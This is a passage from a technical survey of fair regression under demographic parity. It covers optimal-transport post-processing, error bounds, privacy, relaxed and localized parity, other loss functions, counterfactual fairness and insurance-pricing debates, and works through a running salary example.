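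$$\mathbb{E}\,|g^*-\hat g|\ \lesssim\ \max\Big\{b_n^{-1/2},\ \ \sum_s p_s N_s^{-1/2},\ \ \sqrt{K/M}\Big\}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor that does not depend on the sample sizes. The first term is the average error of the base model after training on $n$ labelled people; for a correctly specified linear regression, it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The sum is the error in the estimated group distributions. The last term is the error from estimating the shares of the $K$ groups from $M$ people. When unlabelled data are plentiful, as they usually are, the base model's error dominates.

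In the salary example, suppose the base model is perfect and we have the same 1,000 unlabelled people as before. The estimated fair salary for the median member of group A is then 52 thousand, with a standard error of about 1.4 thousand. Most of this error comes from estimating the person's rank, which alone gives a standard error of 1.1 thousand. Four times as much data would halve the total standard error.

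The bound assumes that, within each group, the density of $f^*$'s predictions stays below some upper limit and, wherever predictions occur, above some positive lower limit. The upper limit prevents predictions from bunching together, which would let a small error in the base model change a person's rank a lot. The lower limit rules out gaps and long thin tails, where a small error in rank can mean a large error in salary. Chzhen and colleagues consider the upper limit necessary. They call the lower limit "rather strong" and believe a condition on the moments of the predictions could replace it, because the method performed well on data that probably violate the lower limit. The uniform salaries satisfy both conditions, but real salaries violate the second because they have a long upper tail.

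The correction can also magnify errors in the base model. It stretches group A's range from 20 to 32, so an error of 1 in a person's predicted salary becomes an error of 1.6 in their fair salary. In group B, where the range shrinks from 40 to 32, the same error becomes 0.8.

### Whether another method could do better

Training the model and correcting it afterwards might seem wasteful compared with a method that aims at the fair predictor from the start. Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, shows that in many settings nothing is lost, at least in how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate. The standard of comparison is the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any algorithm can achieve over a given class of problems. Fukuchi measures error as the average squared distance from the best fair predictor, and proves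 that

$$\mathcal{E}_n\ \le\ \bar{\mathcal{E}}_n\ \le\ C\Big(L^2\sum_s w_s\,\mathcal{E}_{n_s}+\text{error in the correction}\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the minimax error of ordinary regression, $\bar{\mathcal{E}}$ is the minimax error under demographic parity, and $w_s$ is the weight on group $s$. The lower bound follows from the case where all groups are identical. Ordinary predictions are then already fair, so an algorithm that solves the fair problem well also solves the ordinary one well, and fair regression can't be easier than ordinary regression. The upper bound comes from a post-processing algorithm that fits the best ordinary regression on half the data and estimates the correction on the other half.

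When the correction is easier to estimate than the regression, the two sides shrink at the same rate, and post-processing is optimal up to a constant. This is usual, because a regression may depend on dozens of features, while the correction for each group is an increasing function of a single number. By the classical rates, estimating a function of ten features with two derivatives gives a squared error of order $n^{-2/7}$, while estimating a function of one variable with the same smoothness gives $n^{-4/5}$. With 10,000 people, and ignoring constants, these errors are about 0.07 and 0.0006.

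The theorem has several conditions:

- Outcomes are bounded, and each group's predictions have a density.
- The correction never stretches or compresses a difference between two predictions by more than a factor $L$. In the salary example, $L=1.6$ is enough.
- The predictions satisfy a Poincaré-type inequality, which fails if a group's predictions form separate clusters with a gap between them.
- The class of problems builds in no prior knowledge of how outcomes relate to features or how the groups differ, and any weighted average of two possible regression functions is also possible.

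Optimality here also concerns only rates among algorithms that reach parity in the limit of infinite data, so results can still differ greatly in finite samples. It does not cover the sort-and-look-up algorithm. Fukuchi instead estimates the correction by constrained optimization over families of convex functions, and acknowledges that this may be hard to compute.

Fukuchi improves on the earlier accuracy bound mainly by weakening the assumptions about densities and proving that no other method has a better rate. The two advantages Fukuchi lists are smaller than they sound. The first is that the earlier bound requires large errors in the base model to be very rare, which is true of the preprint, but the conference version requires only a bound on the average error. The second is that the earlier bound cannot shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. However, that bound is on absolute error, and an absolute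 error of $n^{-1/2}$ usually corresponds to a squared error of $1/n$, which shrinks at least as fast as any rate Fukuchi proves for the correction.

### Keeping the data private

The lookup lists consist of real people's predictions, and anyone who can query the corrected model can learn something about those people. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) limits this leakage through differential privacy. An algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if replacing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the probability changes by at most about 10%.

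Their algorithm divides the range of predictions into $k$ bins and computes the share of the $n$ unlabelled people in each combination of group and bin. It then adds Laplace noise with scale $2/(n\varepsilon)$ to every share. It doesn't use the data anywhere else, so all later steps are automatically private. Noisy shares can be negative, which would make a cumulative distribution function decrease, so the algorithm replaces each function with a close one that never decreases. It then computes a barycenter and an optimal transport plan from each group's bins to it. If the plan splits a bin among several others, the algorithm assigns each person in that bin to one of them at random, as it does for tied predictions.

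This protects the features and group membership of the people in the unlabelled sample, but the base model needs its own private training method to protect the people whose data trained it. Choosing the number of bins by trial and error on private data can also leak information.

The noise in each cell's count has a typical size of $2/\varepsilon$ people, whatever the sample size. With the 1,000 people of the salary example and ten bins of width 5, each occupied bin in group A holds about 100 people, and this count varies by about 10 from sample to sample. With $\varepsilon=1$, the noise changes the count by about 2 people, which hardly matters. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the change is about 20 people, twice the sampling variation.

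The theory of Xian and colleagues gives the same picture. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the extra squared error with $K$ groups is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{kK}{n}}+\frac{kK}{n\varepsilon}+\frac1k,$$

plus a multiple of the base model's average error. The terms come from sampling, the privacy noise and the rounding of predictions to bins. The KS distance exceeds its target by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n_{\min}}}+\frac{\sqrt k}{n_{\min}\,\varepsilon},$$

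where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. Rounding does not appear in the fairness bound, so fewer bins always tighten it, at the expense of accuracy. The extreme case is a single bin, which gives the constant prediction. For accuracy, the best number of bins grows like $n^{1/3}$, which is about ten for 1,000 people.

Xian and colleagues tested the algorithm on Communities and Crime and on Law School, a data set of US law students' grades. The smallest groups in these data sets had 679 and 628 people for fitting the correction. To isolate the error added by the correction, they applied it to the true outcomes instead of to a model's predictions. The results barely depended on $\varepsilon$ until it fell to 0.1 or the number of bins became very large. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ on Law School, 60 bins gave worse combinations of error and fairness than 36 almost everywhere. When data were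 few or $\varepsilon$ was small, aiming for exact parity could also increase the error without making the predictions fairer, because the correction then equalised the noise.

Xian and colleagues cite proofs that no differentially private algorithm can guarantee exact group fairness on its training data unless it predicts a constant. A predictor that is exactly fair on one data set may be unfair after a single record changes, and privacy requires the algorithm to behave almost identically on both. Their guarantee is therefore approximate and holds with high probability. *Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients* (2025) instead makes the training itself both private and fair, using a Wasserstein penalty on differences between groups. It reports that privacy had little effect on how well a logistic regression fit the data.

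### Where the estimates break down

**Small groups.** The smallest group limits how close the predictor can come to parity, however large the others are. For the $6/\sqrt{N+1}$ bound to guarantee an expected KS distance of 0.05, the smaller group needs about 14,400 unlabelled people. If that group makes up 5% of the population, the full sample must have about 288,000 people. Groups quickly become small when they are defined by several attributes, such as race, sex and age band. With 20 unlabelled people, a group's rank list has ten entries, so its members can receive only 11 different salaries.

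The errors also don't average out within a group, because everyone near the same rank has the same displacement. Checking parity on the sample used to fit the correction can miss this problem, so Wang and colleagues distinguish between meeting a fairness constraint on the calibration data and meeting it on held-out data.

**Tails.** Anyone whose prediction exceeds everything in their group's rank list gets rank 1, no matter how far it exceeds the list. They then receive the average of the highest values in the lookup lists, which can be erratic. If B's lookup list includes one person with a predicted salary of 1,000, a member of group A with rank 1 and a predicted salary of 50 gets a fair salary of about $0.4\times 50+0.6\times 1000=620$. This happens to only about one member of group A in 200, so it barely changes the KS distance. Restricting predictions to a fixed range beforehand, as Wang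 and colleagues and Xian and colleagues do, limits the effect.

**Shifting populations.** All the guarantees assume that new people come from the same population as the unlabelled sample. Suppose that after the employer fits the correction, group A gains experience and its predicted salaries rise by 5, to between 35 and 55, while group B stays the same. Under the old rank list, every member of group A gets too high a rank, and a quarter get rank 1. Group A's average fair salary rises to 59, while group B's stays at 52, and the KS distance is 0.25. A larger original sample would not have helped. The same failure occurs from the first day if the unlabelled data come from current employees but the predictions are for applicants.

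*AdapFair* (2024) raises a similar problem for classifiers, where a threshold that equalises the groups' rates of "yes" predictions in one data set may not equalise them in another. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) proposes auditing fairness over all populations within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the data, not only the observed one.

Some shifts leave parity intact. If the groups' shares change but the distribution of predictions within each group does not, both groups still receive the same distribution of salaries, and only the weights are out of date. If the market starts to pay differently for the same features, parity still holds because the correction does not use outcomes, but the predictions become less accurate. Restoring parity after a shift in the features requires only new unlabelled data and sorting the predictions again. Restoring accuracy requires new outcomes and a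 new base model.

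## Allowing some disparity, and losses other than squared error

Exact parity adds 104 to the squared error of the predicted salaries, but an employer who accepts a small remaining difference between the groups can avoid much of that increase. Researchers define the permitted difference either as a fraction of the original disparity or as a fixed amount, and some require parity only on part of the salary scale.

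### Keeping a fraction of the original disparity

Chzhen and Schreuder look for the most accurate predictor whose unfairness is at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the unfairness of $f^*$. Unfairness is again the weighted squared $W_2$ distance to the barycenter, 104 for the salaries. The best predictor is a mix of the regression function and the exactly fair predictor:

$$f_\alpha=\sqrt\alpha\,f^*+(1-\sqrt\alpha)\,g^*.$$

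Each prediction moves a fraction $1-\sqrt\alpha$ of the way from $f^*$ to $g^*$, so the added squared error is $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2$ times what it would be if predictions moved all the way. With $\alpha=1/4$, each prediction moves halfway. Predicted salaries run from 33 to 59 in group A and from 38 to 74 in group B, and the added error is 26 instead of 104. The remaining unfairness also happens to be 26, and the KS distance falls from 0.75 to 0.42.

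The triangle inequality shows why no other predictor does better. Define the distance between two sets of group distributions as the square root of the weighted sum of their squared $W_2$ distances. The original salary distributions lie $\sqrt{104}\approx 10.2$ from their barycenter, and at least that far from any other single distribution. Now take any predictor. Travel from the original distributions to the predictor's distributions, and from there to the predictor's own barycenter. The first leg is no longer than the square root of the added error, and the second leg is the square root of the remaining unfairness. Together they lead to a single shared distribution, so

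$$\sqrt{\text{added error}}+\sqrt{\text{unfairness}}\ \ge\ 10.2.$$

The mix reaches this limit because it moves every group straight towards the barycenter.

The trade-off is steepest near exact parity. Keeping 1% of the unfairness reduces the added error from 104 to 84, and keeping half of it reduces the added error to 8.9, less than 9% of the error added by exact parity. Chzhen and Schreuder emphasise this second figure, but because unfairness is a squared quantity, halving it shrinks the gap at each rank by only 29%. The people at the two medians would move from 40 and 60 to 43.5 and 57.7.

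Chzhen and Schreuder prove that, however large the sample, any estimator that reliably satisfies the constraint has an error of at least $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2$ times the original unfairness. They also show that the mixes form the whole Pareto frontier, so every other predictor is worse than some mix on one criterion and no better on the other. Every value of $\alpha$ gives a mix on this frontier, so efficiency alone cannot determine which value to use.

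Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees*, suggest using the relative relaxation to phase in fair wages over several periods. They measure unfairness by the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average absolute gap between values at the same rank. In the salary example, an even mix of $f^*$ and $g^*$ keeps half of this unfairness. An employer could move every salary a fifth of the way to its fair value each year for five years. Group A's average salary would rise by 2.4 a year and group B's would fall by 1.6, with no change in the wage bill. The added squared error would be about 4 in the first year, 17 in the second and 37 in the third, and would reach 104 in the fifth.

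### A cap on the gap itself

Employees cannot tell from a fraction how large a gap remains. Halving the gap leaves 10 if it was 20, but 1 if it was 2. Wang and colleagues instead require the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups to be at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$, measured in thousands for the salaries. This cap means the same thing for every employer, but someone has to update it as salaries rise.

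Rank matching still works here. Wang and colleagues prove that sorting each group's new predictions into the order of the old ones never moves two groups further apart, and we already know that it does not increase the loss. The task is therefore to choose two new salaries at each rank. Let $\bar Q=p_AQ_A+p_BQ_B$ be the weighted average of the two salaries at a given rank and $\Delta=Q_B-Q_A$ the gap between them, and mark the new values with a tilde. Then

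$$p_A(\tilde Q_A-Q_A)^2+p_B(\tilde Q_B-Q_B)^2=(\tilde{\bar Q}-\bar Q)^2+p_Ap_B(\tilde\Delta-\Delta)^2.$$

This is the familiar rule that the mean of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, applied to the two changes in salary. The first term on the right is the squared change in the weighted average, and the second depends only on the change in the gap. Since the cap restricts only the gap, changing the average would add error for nothing. The best solution leaves the average at $36+32u$ and chooses the permitted gap closest to the original one, $10+20u$. The new salaries are then

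$$\tilde Q_A=\bar Q-p_B\tilde\Delta,\qquad \tilde Q_B=\bar Q+p_A\tilde\Delta.$$

How the gap shrinks depends on which Wasserstein distance the cap applies to:

- $W_2$ is the root-mean-square gap. The best response multiplies the gap at every rank by the same factor, which statisticians call shrinkage.
- $W_1$ is the average absolute gap. The best response subtracts the same amount from the gap at every rank and stops at zero, which is known as soft-thresholding.
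- $W_\infty$ is the largest gap at any rank. The best response clips every gap above the cap down to the cap and leaves the others alone.

The differences come from how each distance weights the gaps. Under $W_1$, cutting a gap by 1 reduces the distance by the same amount at every rank, but the squared error it adds grows with the cuts already made at that rank, so spreading the cuts evenly adds the least error. Under $W_2$, cutting a large gap reduces the distance more than cutting a small one by the same amount, so large gaps shrink by more. Under $W_\infty$, only gaps above the cap need to be cut.

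For the salaries, these distances are 20.8 ($W_2$), 20 ($W_1$) and 30 ($W_\infty$). The table shows what happens when the employer halves each of them.

| Cap | New gap at rank $u$ | Change in A (lowest, median, highest) | Change in B (lowest, median, highest) | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_2\le 10.4$ | $5+10u$ | +3, +6, +9 | −2, −4, −6 | 26 |
| $W_1\le 10$ | $20u$ | +6, +6, +6 | −4, −4, −4 | 24 |
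| $W_\infty\le 15$ | $10+20u$, at most 15 | 0, +3, +9 | 0, −2, −6 | 13.5 |
| Exact parity | 0 | +6, +12, +18 | −4, −8, −12 | 104 |

Halving $W_2$ gives the same predictor as $\alpha=1/4$. The best-paid members of group A gain most, because the gap was largest at the top.

The lowest-paid members of group A do best under the $W_1$ cap, gaining twice as much as under the $W_2$ cap. Everyone in the group gets the same rise of 6. Group B is paid more at every rank, so the $W_1$ distance equals the difference in means, and the result is the same as going halfway to mean parity. With a tighter cap of $W_1\le 5$, however, the lowest 29% of ranks have equal pay in both groups, while a gap of 14 remains at the top.

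Clipping changes nothing for the bottom quarter of either group, where the gap was already below 15, even though the lowest salary in group B is a third higher than the lowest in group A. It suits an employer who worries about a few very large gaps, but does little for one who worries about low pay. Its small increase in loss doesn't make it more efficient than the other two rules, because it leaves an average gap of 14.4, while each of them leaves 10. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations, where the groups differed most in the upper tail, clipping left about 62% of the ranks unchanged.

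All three rules leave the weighted average at every rank unchanged, so the wage bill stays the same. Wang and colleagues prove that the rules also preserve the order of salaries within each group, which a different rule could reverse by cutting the gap more at one rank than at the next.

With three or more groups there is usually no closed formula. For a $W_\infty$ cap of $\varepsilon$, one can choose an interval of width $\varepsilon$ at each rank and move every group's value to the nearest point in it. Suppose three equally large groups have salaries of 40, 45 and 60 at some rank, and the cap is 15. The best interval runs from 42.5 to 57.5, so the outer groups each move by 2.5 and the middle one does not move. For $W_1$ and $W_2$, the cap applies to all ranks combined, so Wang and colleagues solve for them together by numerical optimization. A small group's predictions still move farther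 than a large group's, as they do under exact parity. In a simulation with groups of 20%, 30% and 50% and a $W_2$ cap at half the original distance, the smallest group's predictions moved almost three times as far as the largest group's.

### Parity on part of the scale

Sometimes only part of the scale affects anybody. A hospital may give intensive monitoring to patients whose predicted risk exceeds a critical level, and a housing authority may help only the applicants at the top of its ranking. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, use these cases to argue for parity only above a threshold $c$. For every value from $c$ upwards, each group must have the same fraction of predictions at or below it. In the basic version the user also fixes the fraction $r$ of each group that stays at or below $c$. The best predictor then gives a person at rank $u$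 in group $s$

$$\tilde Q_s(u)=\begin{cases}\min\{c,\;Q_s(u)\} & u\le r,\\[2pt] \max\{c,\;\sum_{s'}p_{s'}Q_{s'}(u)\} & u>r.\end{cases}$$

People up to rank $r$ keep their old prediction unless it exceeds the threshold. People above rank $r$ get the exactly fair prediction, raised to the threshold if it is lower.

Suppose the employer's top pay band starts at 60 and should contain a quarter of each group. The top quarter of each group then receives the exactly fair salaries, from 60 to 68. The rest of group A keeps its salaries of 30 to 45. In group B, everyone between the median and the 75th percentile drops to 60. The added squared error is 50.5, about half the added error under full parity.

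The saving comes with a jump in predicted salaries at the threshold. Two members of group A just either side of the 75th percentile had almost the same predicted salary, about 45, but now one gets 45 and the other 60. In group B, people whose predicted salaries ranged from 60 to 70 now all get the same one. Le Nhat and colleagues observe the same pattern in simulated data, with a gap in predictions below the threshold in one group and a cluster near it in the other.

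They also study a version in which the user fixes only the threshold and the method chooses the $r$ that adds the least squared error. For the salaries, this nearly empties the top band. It puts 3.75% of each group above 60, compared with half of group B and none of group A before. It lowers most of the upper half of group B to 60, adds 39.6 to the squared error and reduces the average salary from 52 to 49.4. Group A gets almost no new access to high pay, although the constraint holds exactly. An employer who wants to open the top band to group A should therefore fix the share as well.

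If the exactly fair prediction at rank $r$ is below the threshold $c$, the people just above that rank must receive slightly more than $c$. There is no smallest number above $c$, so no exact optimum exists. Le Nhat and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount to the threshold ($0.00001$ in their experiments), which changes the error very little.

Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, require parity only at a few chosen points. They note that pay-reporting rules in the EU and the UK require medians and quartiles, and that lending audits in the US compare approval rates at the cutoffs lenders use. For each chosen pair of a threshold $z_m$ and a level $\ell_m$, a fraction $\ell_m$ of the predictions in every group must be at or below $z_m$. Adding pairs brings the predictor closer to full parity.

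To find the best predictor, they restrict predictions to a grid of $k$ values and choose, for each person, the grid value $y$ that minimizes

$$p_s\,(y-f^*(x,s))^2+\sum_m\lambda_{s,m}\,\mathbf 1\{y\le z_m\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{y\le z_m\}$ is 1 if the prediction is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The multiplier $\lambda_{s,m}$ penalizes predictions on the lower side if it is positive and rewards them if it is negative. The algorithm adjusts the multipliers for each group until the right fraction of predictions is on each side.

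A person's prediction therefore either stays the same, up to rounding, or moves just far enough to cross a threshold. Suppose the employer wants half of each group at or below 52. The upper half of group A, originally between 40 and 50, moves to just above 52. In group B, people between 52 and 60 drop to 52, and nobody else moves. This adds only about 14 to the squared error, but the best-paid person in group A now earns barely more than 52, while the best-paid person in group B still earns 80.

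Charpentier and colleagues describe this kind of constraint as equivalent to fixing the groups' quantiles, here the medians. That holds if predictions are spread continuously around the threshold, but the optimal predictor leaves a gap there in each group. Nobody in group A has a prediction between 40 and 52, and nobody in group B has one between 52 and 60. A company that reports the median as the midpoint of the two middle salaries would publish 46 for group A and 56 for group B.

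Charpentier and colleagues prefer such constraints to optimal transport because they are easier to explain and less sensitive to outliers and heavy tails. One extreme salary, for example, barely affects the fraction of people below 52. But their guarantee is useful only with many people or a coarse grid. Apart from constants, the expected violation is at most $1/\sqrt N+k^2/N$ for $N$ unlabelled people and $k$ grid values. With 1,000 people, the second term is 0.1 for 10 grid values but 10 for 100 grid values, which is too large to guarantee anything.

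### Losses other than squared error

Squared error is a natural choice for predicting an average, but not for every task. An insurer may want to predict the 75th percentile of a patient's costs, using the pinball loss from quantile regression. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, limits the influence of outliers. A Poisson likelihood often suits counts, such as hospital visits. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the transport argument to all of these under exact parity.

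Other losses lack the property that let us ignore the noise in $Y$ under squared error. Feng and colleagues replace it with an assumption that one score, $f^*(X,S)$, contains everything the features and the group reveal about the outcome:

$$Y\perp (X,S)\mid f^*(X,S).$$

Here $f^*$ is the best predictor for the chosen loss, such as a conditional median. Under this assumption, the expected loss depends only on a person's score $z$ and their prediction $q$, so we can write it as a cost $C(z,q)$ of moving from one to the other. A second condition, $\partial^2 C/\partial z\,\partial q<0$, means that raising a prediction is more worthwhile for a person with a higher score. The swap argument for squared error then carries over, and matching by rank is again cheapest. What remains is to choose one value for each rank:

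$$\tilde Q(u)\in\arg\min_q\ \sum_s p_s\,C(Q_s(u),q).$$

This gives the weighted mean for squared error, as before, and also for cross-entropy loss on predicted probabilities. For Poisson regression, the method averages the expected counts, not their logarithms, although the model works on the log scale. If people at the same rank have expected counts of 2 in group A and 4 in group B, both receive a prediction of $0.4\times2+0.6\times4=3.2$.

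With absolute error, the best value at each rank is instead the median of a mixture of the two groups' outcome distributions. Suppose the actual salaries of the people with predicted salaries of 40 and 60 vary around these values with normally distributed noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the shared prediction is about 52.7, close to the 52 from squared error. With a standard deviation of 2 it is about 58.1, and as the noise disappears it approaches 60, the majority's salary. Absolute error therefore moves the minority almost all the way to the majority when outcomes are predictable. There is usually no closed formula because the answer depends on the noise.

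The single-score assumption holds for Poisson counts and yes/no outcomes, where one number determines the whole distribution, and for models that add the same noise to everyone's score. Feng and colleagues call it mild, but it is much stronger for salaries and medical costs. It rules out, for example, two patients with the same median cost of 5,000 dollars when one has steady bills and the other has a small chance of a 100,000-dollar bill. It also rules out one group having more variable outcomes than another at the same median, yet differences in spread are a common reason for using quantile regression. Wang and colleagues, who make the same assumption for general losses, acknowledge that it is stronger than ordinary regression needs and that squared error can do without it.

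The condition on the cost is less of a problem. Feng and colleagues verify it for strictly convex losses. The absolute, pinball and Huber losses are not strictly convex because each has straight sections. But if the noise has a positive density everywhere, averaging over it removes those sections, so the condition still holds.

Their estimator does not require $C$ to be known. It first fits a separate model in each group with the chosen loss and converts every prediction to a rank within its group. It then pools the groups and fits one increasing function from rank to outcome, again with the chosen loss. This function can be a step function or a smooth spline. Unlike the squared-error correction, the second stage needs observed outcomes, but pooling helps small groups because they no longer need reliable quantile functions of their own.

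If the single-score assumption fails, the result still satisfies parity as far as the ranks are accurate, because everyone with the same rank gets the same prediction. It is still the best predictor of that form, but a fair predictor of another form may have a smaller loss.

### Counterfactual fairness by transport

All the methods above rank each person against the others in their group. Counterfactual fairness instead concerns what would have happened to the same person in another group. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* shows that, under a particular causal model, applying the barycenter formula separately at each level of ability achieves counterfactual fairness.

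The example is a model that predicts students' grades. Each student has an ability $V$ that does not depend on the group $S$. Ability and group both influence the features $X$, such as homework and class participation, which in turn influence the grade $Y$. Chance events, such as a distracting neighbour, also affect $X$. To construct a counterfactual, one infers the student's ability from $X$ and $S$, switches the group, and draws new features for a student of the same ability in the other group. The predictor is counterfactually fair if the switch leaves the distribution of its predictions unchanged.

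Since the counterfactual keeps only the student's ability, the requirement is the same as demographic parity among students of equal ability:

$$(f\mid V=v,S=s)\ \overset{d}{=}\ (f\mid V=v,S=s')\quad\text{for all } v,s,s'.$$

The best predictor ranks each student among members of their own group with the same ability, and then averages the groups' predictions at that rank and ability. Ability has the same distribution in every group, so parity at each ability level implies overall parity, but not the reverse. Counterfactual fairness therefore increases prediction error by at least as much as overall parity does.

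The two can give very different salaries. Suppose half of each group has high ability. In group A, expected salaries are uniform from 30 to 40 for low ability and from 40 to 50 for high ability. In group B, they are uniform from 40 to 80 at both ability levels. The overall distributions are those of the running example, but correcting within ability levels adds 120 to the mean squared error, rather than 104. A low-ability member of group A with a predicted salary of 39 is near the top of their ability level and receives 61.2. A high-ability member with 41 is near the bottom of theirs and receives 42.8. The correction therefore reverses their order and favours the less able person. This example is extreme, but it shows that ranking people within an ability level rewards whatever else determines their predictions, including luck.

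A predictor that used only ability would also be counterfactually fair, but would ignore everything else in the features that helps predict the outcome. The paper compares these options on simulated data in which features rise with ability in one group and fall in the other. Ordinary parity left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness, while the ability-by-ability correction removed all of it. The root-mean-square error was 85 times that of the uncorrected model under ordinary parity, 101 times under the ability-by-ability correction, and 111 times when predicting from ability alone. The ratios are so large because the simulated outcomes contain almost no noise, so the uncorrected model has very little error.

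The method depends heavily on the causal model. It assumes that ability has the same distribution in every group and is a known function of the features and the group. In practice an analyst has to estimate ability, and the paper acknowledges that bias may remain if the estimate is poor or still carries information about the group. The equal-distribution assumption also settles the earlier dispute about whether ranks are comparable across groups, because it rules out real group differences in ability.

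Estimation is also harder than for ordinary parity. The algorithm divides ability into intervals and applies the sort-and-look-up procedure within each one. Wide intervals mix people of different ability, but narrow ones contain few people. With 1,000 people and ten intervals, group A has about 40 people per interval, so its rank list in each has only 20 entries. With the best number of intervals, the remaining squared-$W_2$ unfairness shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The paper proves that no method can estimate the best counterfactually fair predictor at a faster rate under the same assumptions. Users who can tolerate some unfairness can again mix $f^*$ and the fair predictor with weights $\sqrt\alpha$ and $1-\sqrt\alpha$.

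## Parity when the sensitive attribute cannot be an input

The barycenter correction assigns a salary of 68 to an applicant in group A and 44 to an applicant in group B, although both have an expected salary of 50. If experience alone determines market pay, the two applicants have the same experience and differ only in the sensitive attribute $S$. A court could then treat the gap as the most direct form of discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment. An employer who wants parity without this risk needs a predictor that does not take $S$ as an input.

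### The dispute over insurance premiums

The objection is especially awkward for insurers, whose business is charging riskier people more. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, argue for using the correction anyway. They start with redlining. In the 1930s a US federal agency mapped more than 200 cities by how safe they were for mortgage lending and outlined the riskiest neighbourhoods in red. These had many dilapidated houses and many Black residents. Basing a premium on the state of the houses seems legitimate, unlike basing it on race, but the two are hard to tell apart in such data. Leaving race out therefore achieves little, and an insurer who wants to undo the effect has to know who belongs to which group.

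US Supreme Court justice Harry Blackmun wrote in 1978 that "in order to get beyond racism, we must first take account of race." Those who raise the reverse discrimination objection reply that treating people differently by group is wrong whatever the purpose. They hold that only individuals can have a claim to compensation, and that society should distribute goods by merit.

An EU directive of 2004 requires gender-neutral premiums, but equalising men's and women's average premiums can mean charging them differently for the same predicted risk. In the motor insurance data of Charpentier and colleagues, the chance of a claim within a year is 8.94% for men, 8.20% for women and 8.67% overall. The simplest way to equalise the averages is to raise women's premiums by about 6% and lower men's by 3%. A woman and a man who both have a predicted risk of 8.5% then pay as if their risks were 9.0% and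 8.2%. She pays 9% more than he does, and the insurer has to record each customer's sex to set these premiums. Charpentier and colleagues find this scaling too crude because it ignores differences in the shape of the two distributions. They prefer the barycenter, which equalises the whole distribution and still collects enough to cover expected claims, but it also requires each customer's sex.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, doubt that parity is the right goal for insurers. Their concern is proxy discrimination. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) explains that their definition requires both that the attribute affect the expected cost and that the permitted features carry information about the attribute. Lindholm and colleagues construct a statistical model with no proxy discrimination in which the natural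 price violates demographic parity and the two other popular group criteria, equality of odds and predictive parity (which requires outcomes to be independent of the group among people with the same price). They call this result puzzling and ask readers for comments.

Suppose that men drive more than women, and that accidents depend only on the distance driven. A premium charged per kilometre would not use sex, even indirectly, but men would still pay more on average. Parity would make women who drive little subsidize men who drive a lot. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* warns about this kind of unintended cross-subsidy.

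In the formula for the best prediction without $S$, the features act as proxies for the group only through the weights $\mathbb{P}(S=s\mid X=x)$. Replacing these with fixed weights, such as the group shares $p_s$, therefore removes proxy discrimination. Two versions of the salary example show when this remedy agrees with parity.

Suppose a test determines each person's rank $u$, and test scores have the same distribution in both groups. The market pays $30+20u$ in group A and $40+40u$ in group B. The CVs also mention a hobby that has no effect on pay, which 70% of group A and 20% of group B share. Group A makes up 70% of the people with the hobby and 20% of those without it. Without $S$, the best predictions are $33+26u$ with the hobby and $38+36u$ without it, so the hobby lowers the predicted salary at the median by 10,000 a year. Fixed weights give everyone the barycenter salary, $36+32u$,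 so both camps can accept it.

In the experience example, pay depends only on experience, and group A has less of it. The group-specific predictions are identical at every level of experience, so combining them with fixed weights doesn't change the prediction. Parity still requires the large corrections described at the start of this section.

The dispute is therefore about the second kind of difference, where a feature actually affects the outcome and the groups differ in that feature. Critics of parity would leave such differences alone, while proponents can point to features that reflect discrimination, as the condition of the houses did in the redlined neighbourhoods.

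### The best unaware predictor

In the hobby example, the fair salary depends only on the test score, so a predictor without $S$ does as well as one with it. The total squared distance from $f^*$ is 104, of which deleting $S$ accounts for 78 and parity for the other 26. In the experience example, a predictor without $S$ cannot do as well, because the barycenter gives two different salaries to people with the same experience and an unaware predictor has to give them the same one.

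Divol and Gaucher characterise the best unaware predictor for two groups. Write $\eta(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$ for the best prediction from the features alone, and

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{\mathbb{P}(S=A\mid X=x)}{p_A}-\frac{\mathbb{P}(S=B\mid X=x)}{p_B}.$$

This is positive when the features $x$ are more common in group A than in group B, negative when they are less common, and zero when they are equally common in both.

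Parity only constrains the surplus of each group over the other. In the experience example, half of group A and a quarter of group B have expected salaries between 40 and 50. An unaware rule treats the quarter common to both groups identically, so that quarter cannot cause a difference between them. The predictions for group A's surplus below 50 must therefore match those for group B's surplus above 50.

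However, the rule cannot move a surplus without moving everybody who has the same features. Among 1,000 people, 200 have expected salaries between 30 and 40. They all belong to group A and make up 50% of it, so the rule moves 4 people for each percentage point of surplus. Between 40 and 50 there are 350 people but a surplus of only 25 points, which makes 14 people per point. Moving ambiguous people is inefficient, and the transport cost reflects this:

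$$c(x,y)=\frac{(\eta(x)-y)^2}{|\Delta(x)|}.$$

Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the distributions of features in the two surpluses, and let $\mathrm{OT}_c$ be the lowest total cost of moving one distribution to another. Divol and Gaucher prove that the best fair predictor solves

$$\min_\nu\ \mathrm{OT}_c(\mu_+,\nu)+\mathrm{OT}_c(\mu_-,\nu).$$

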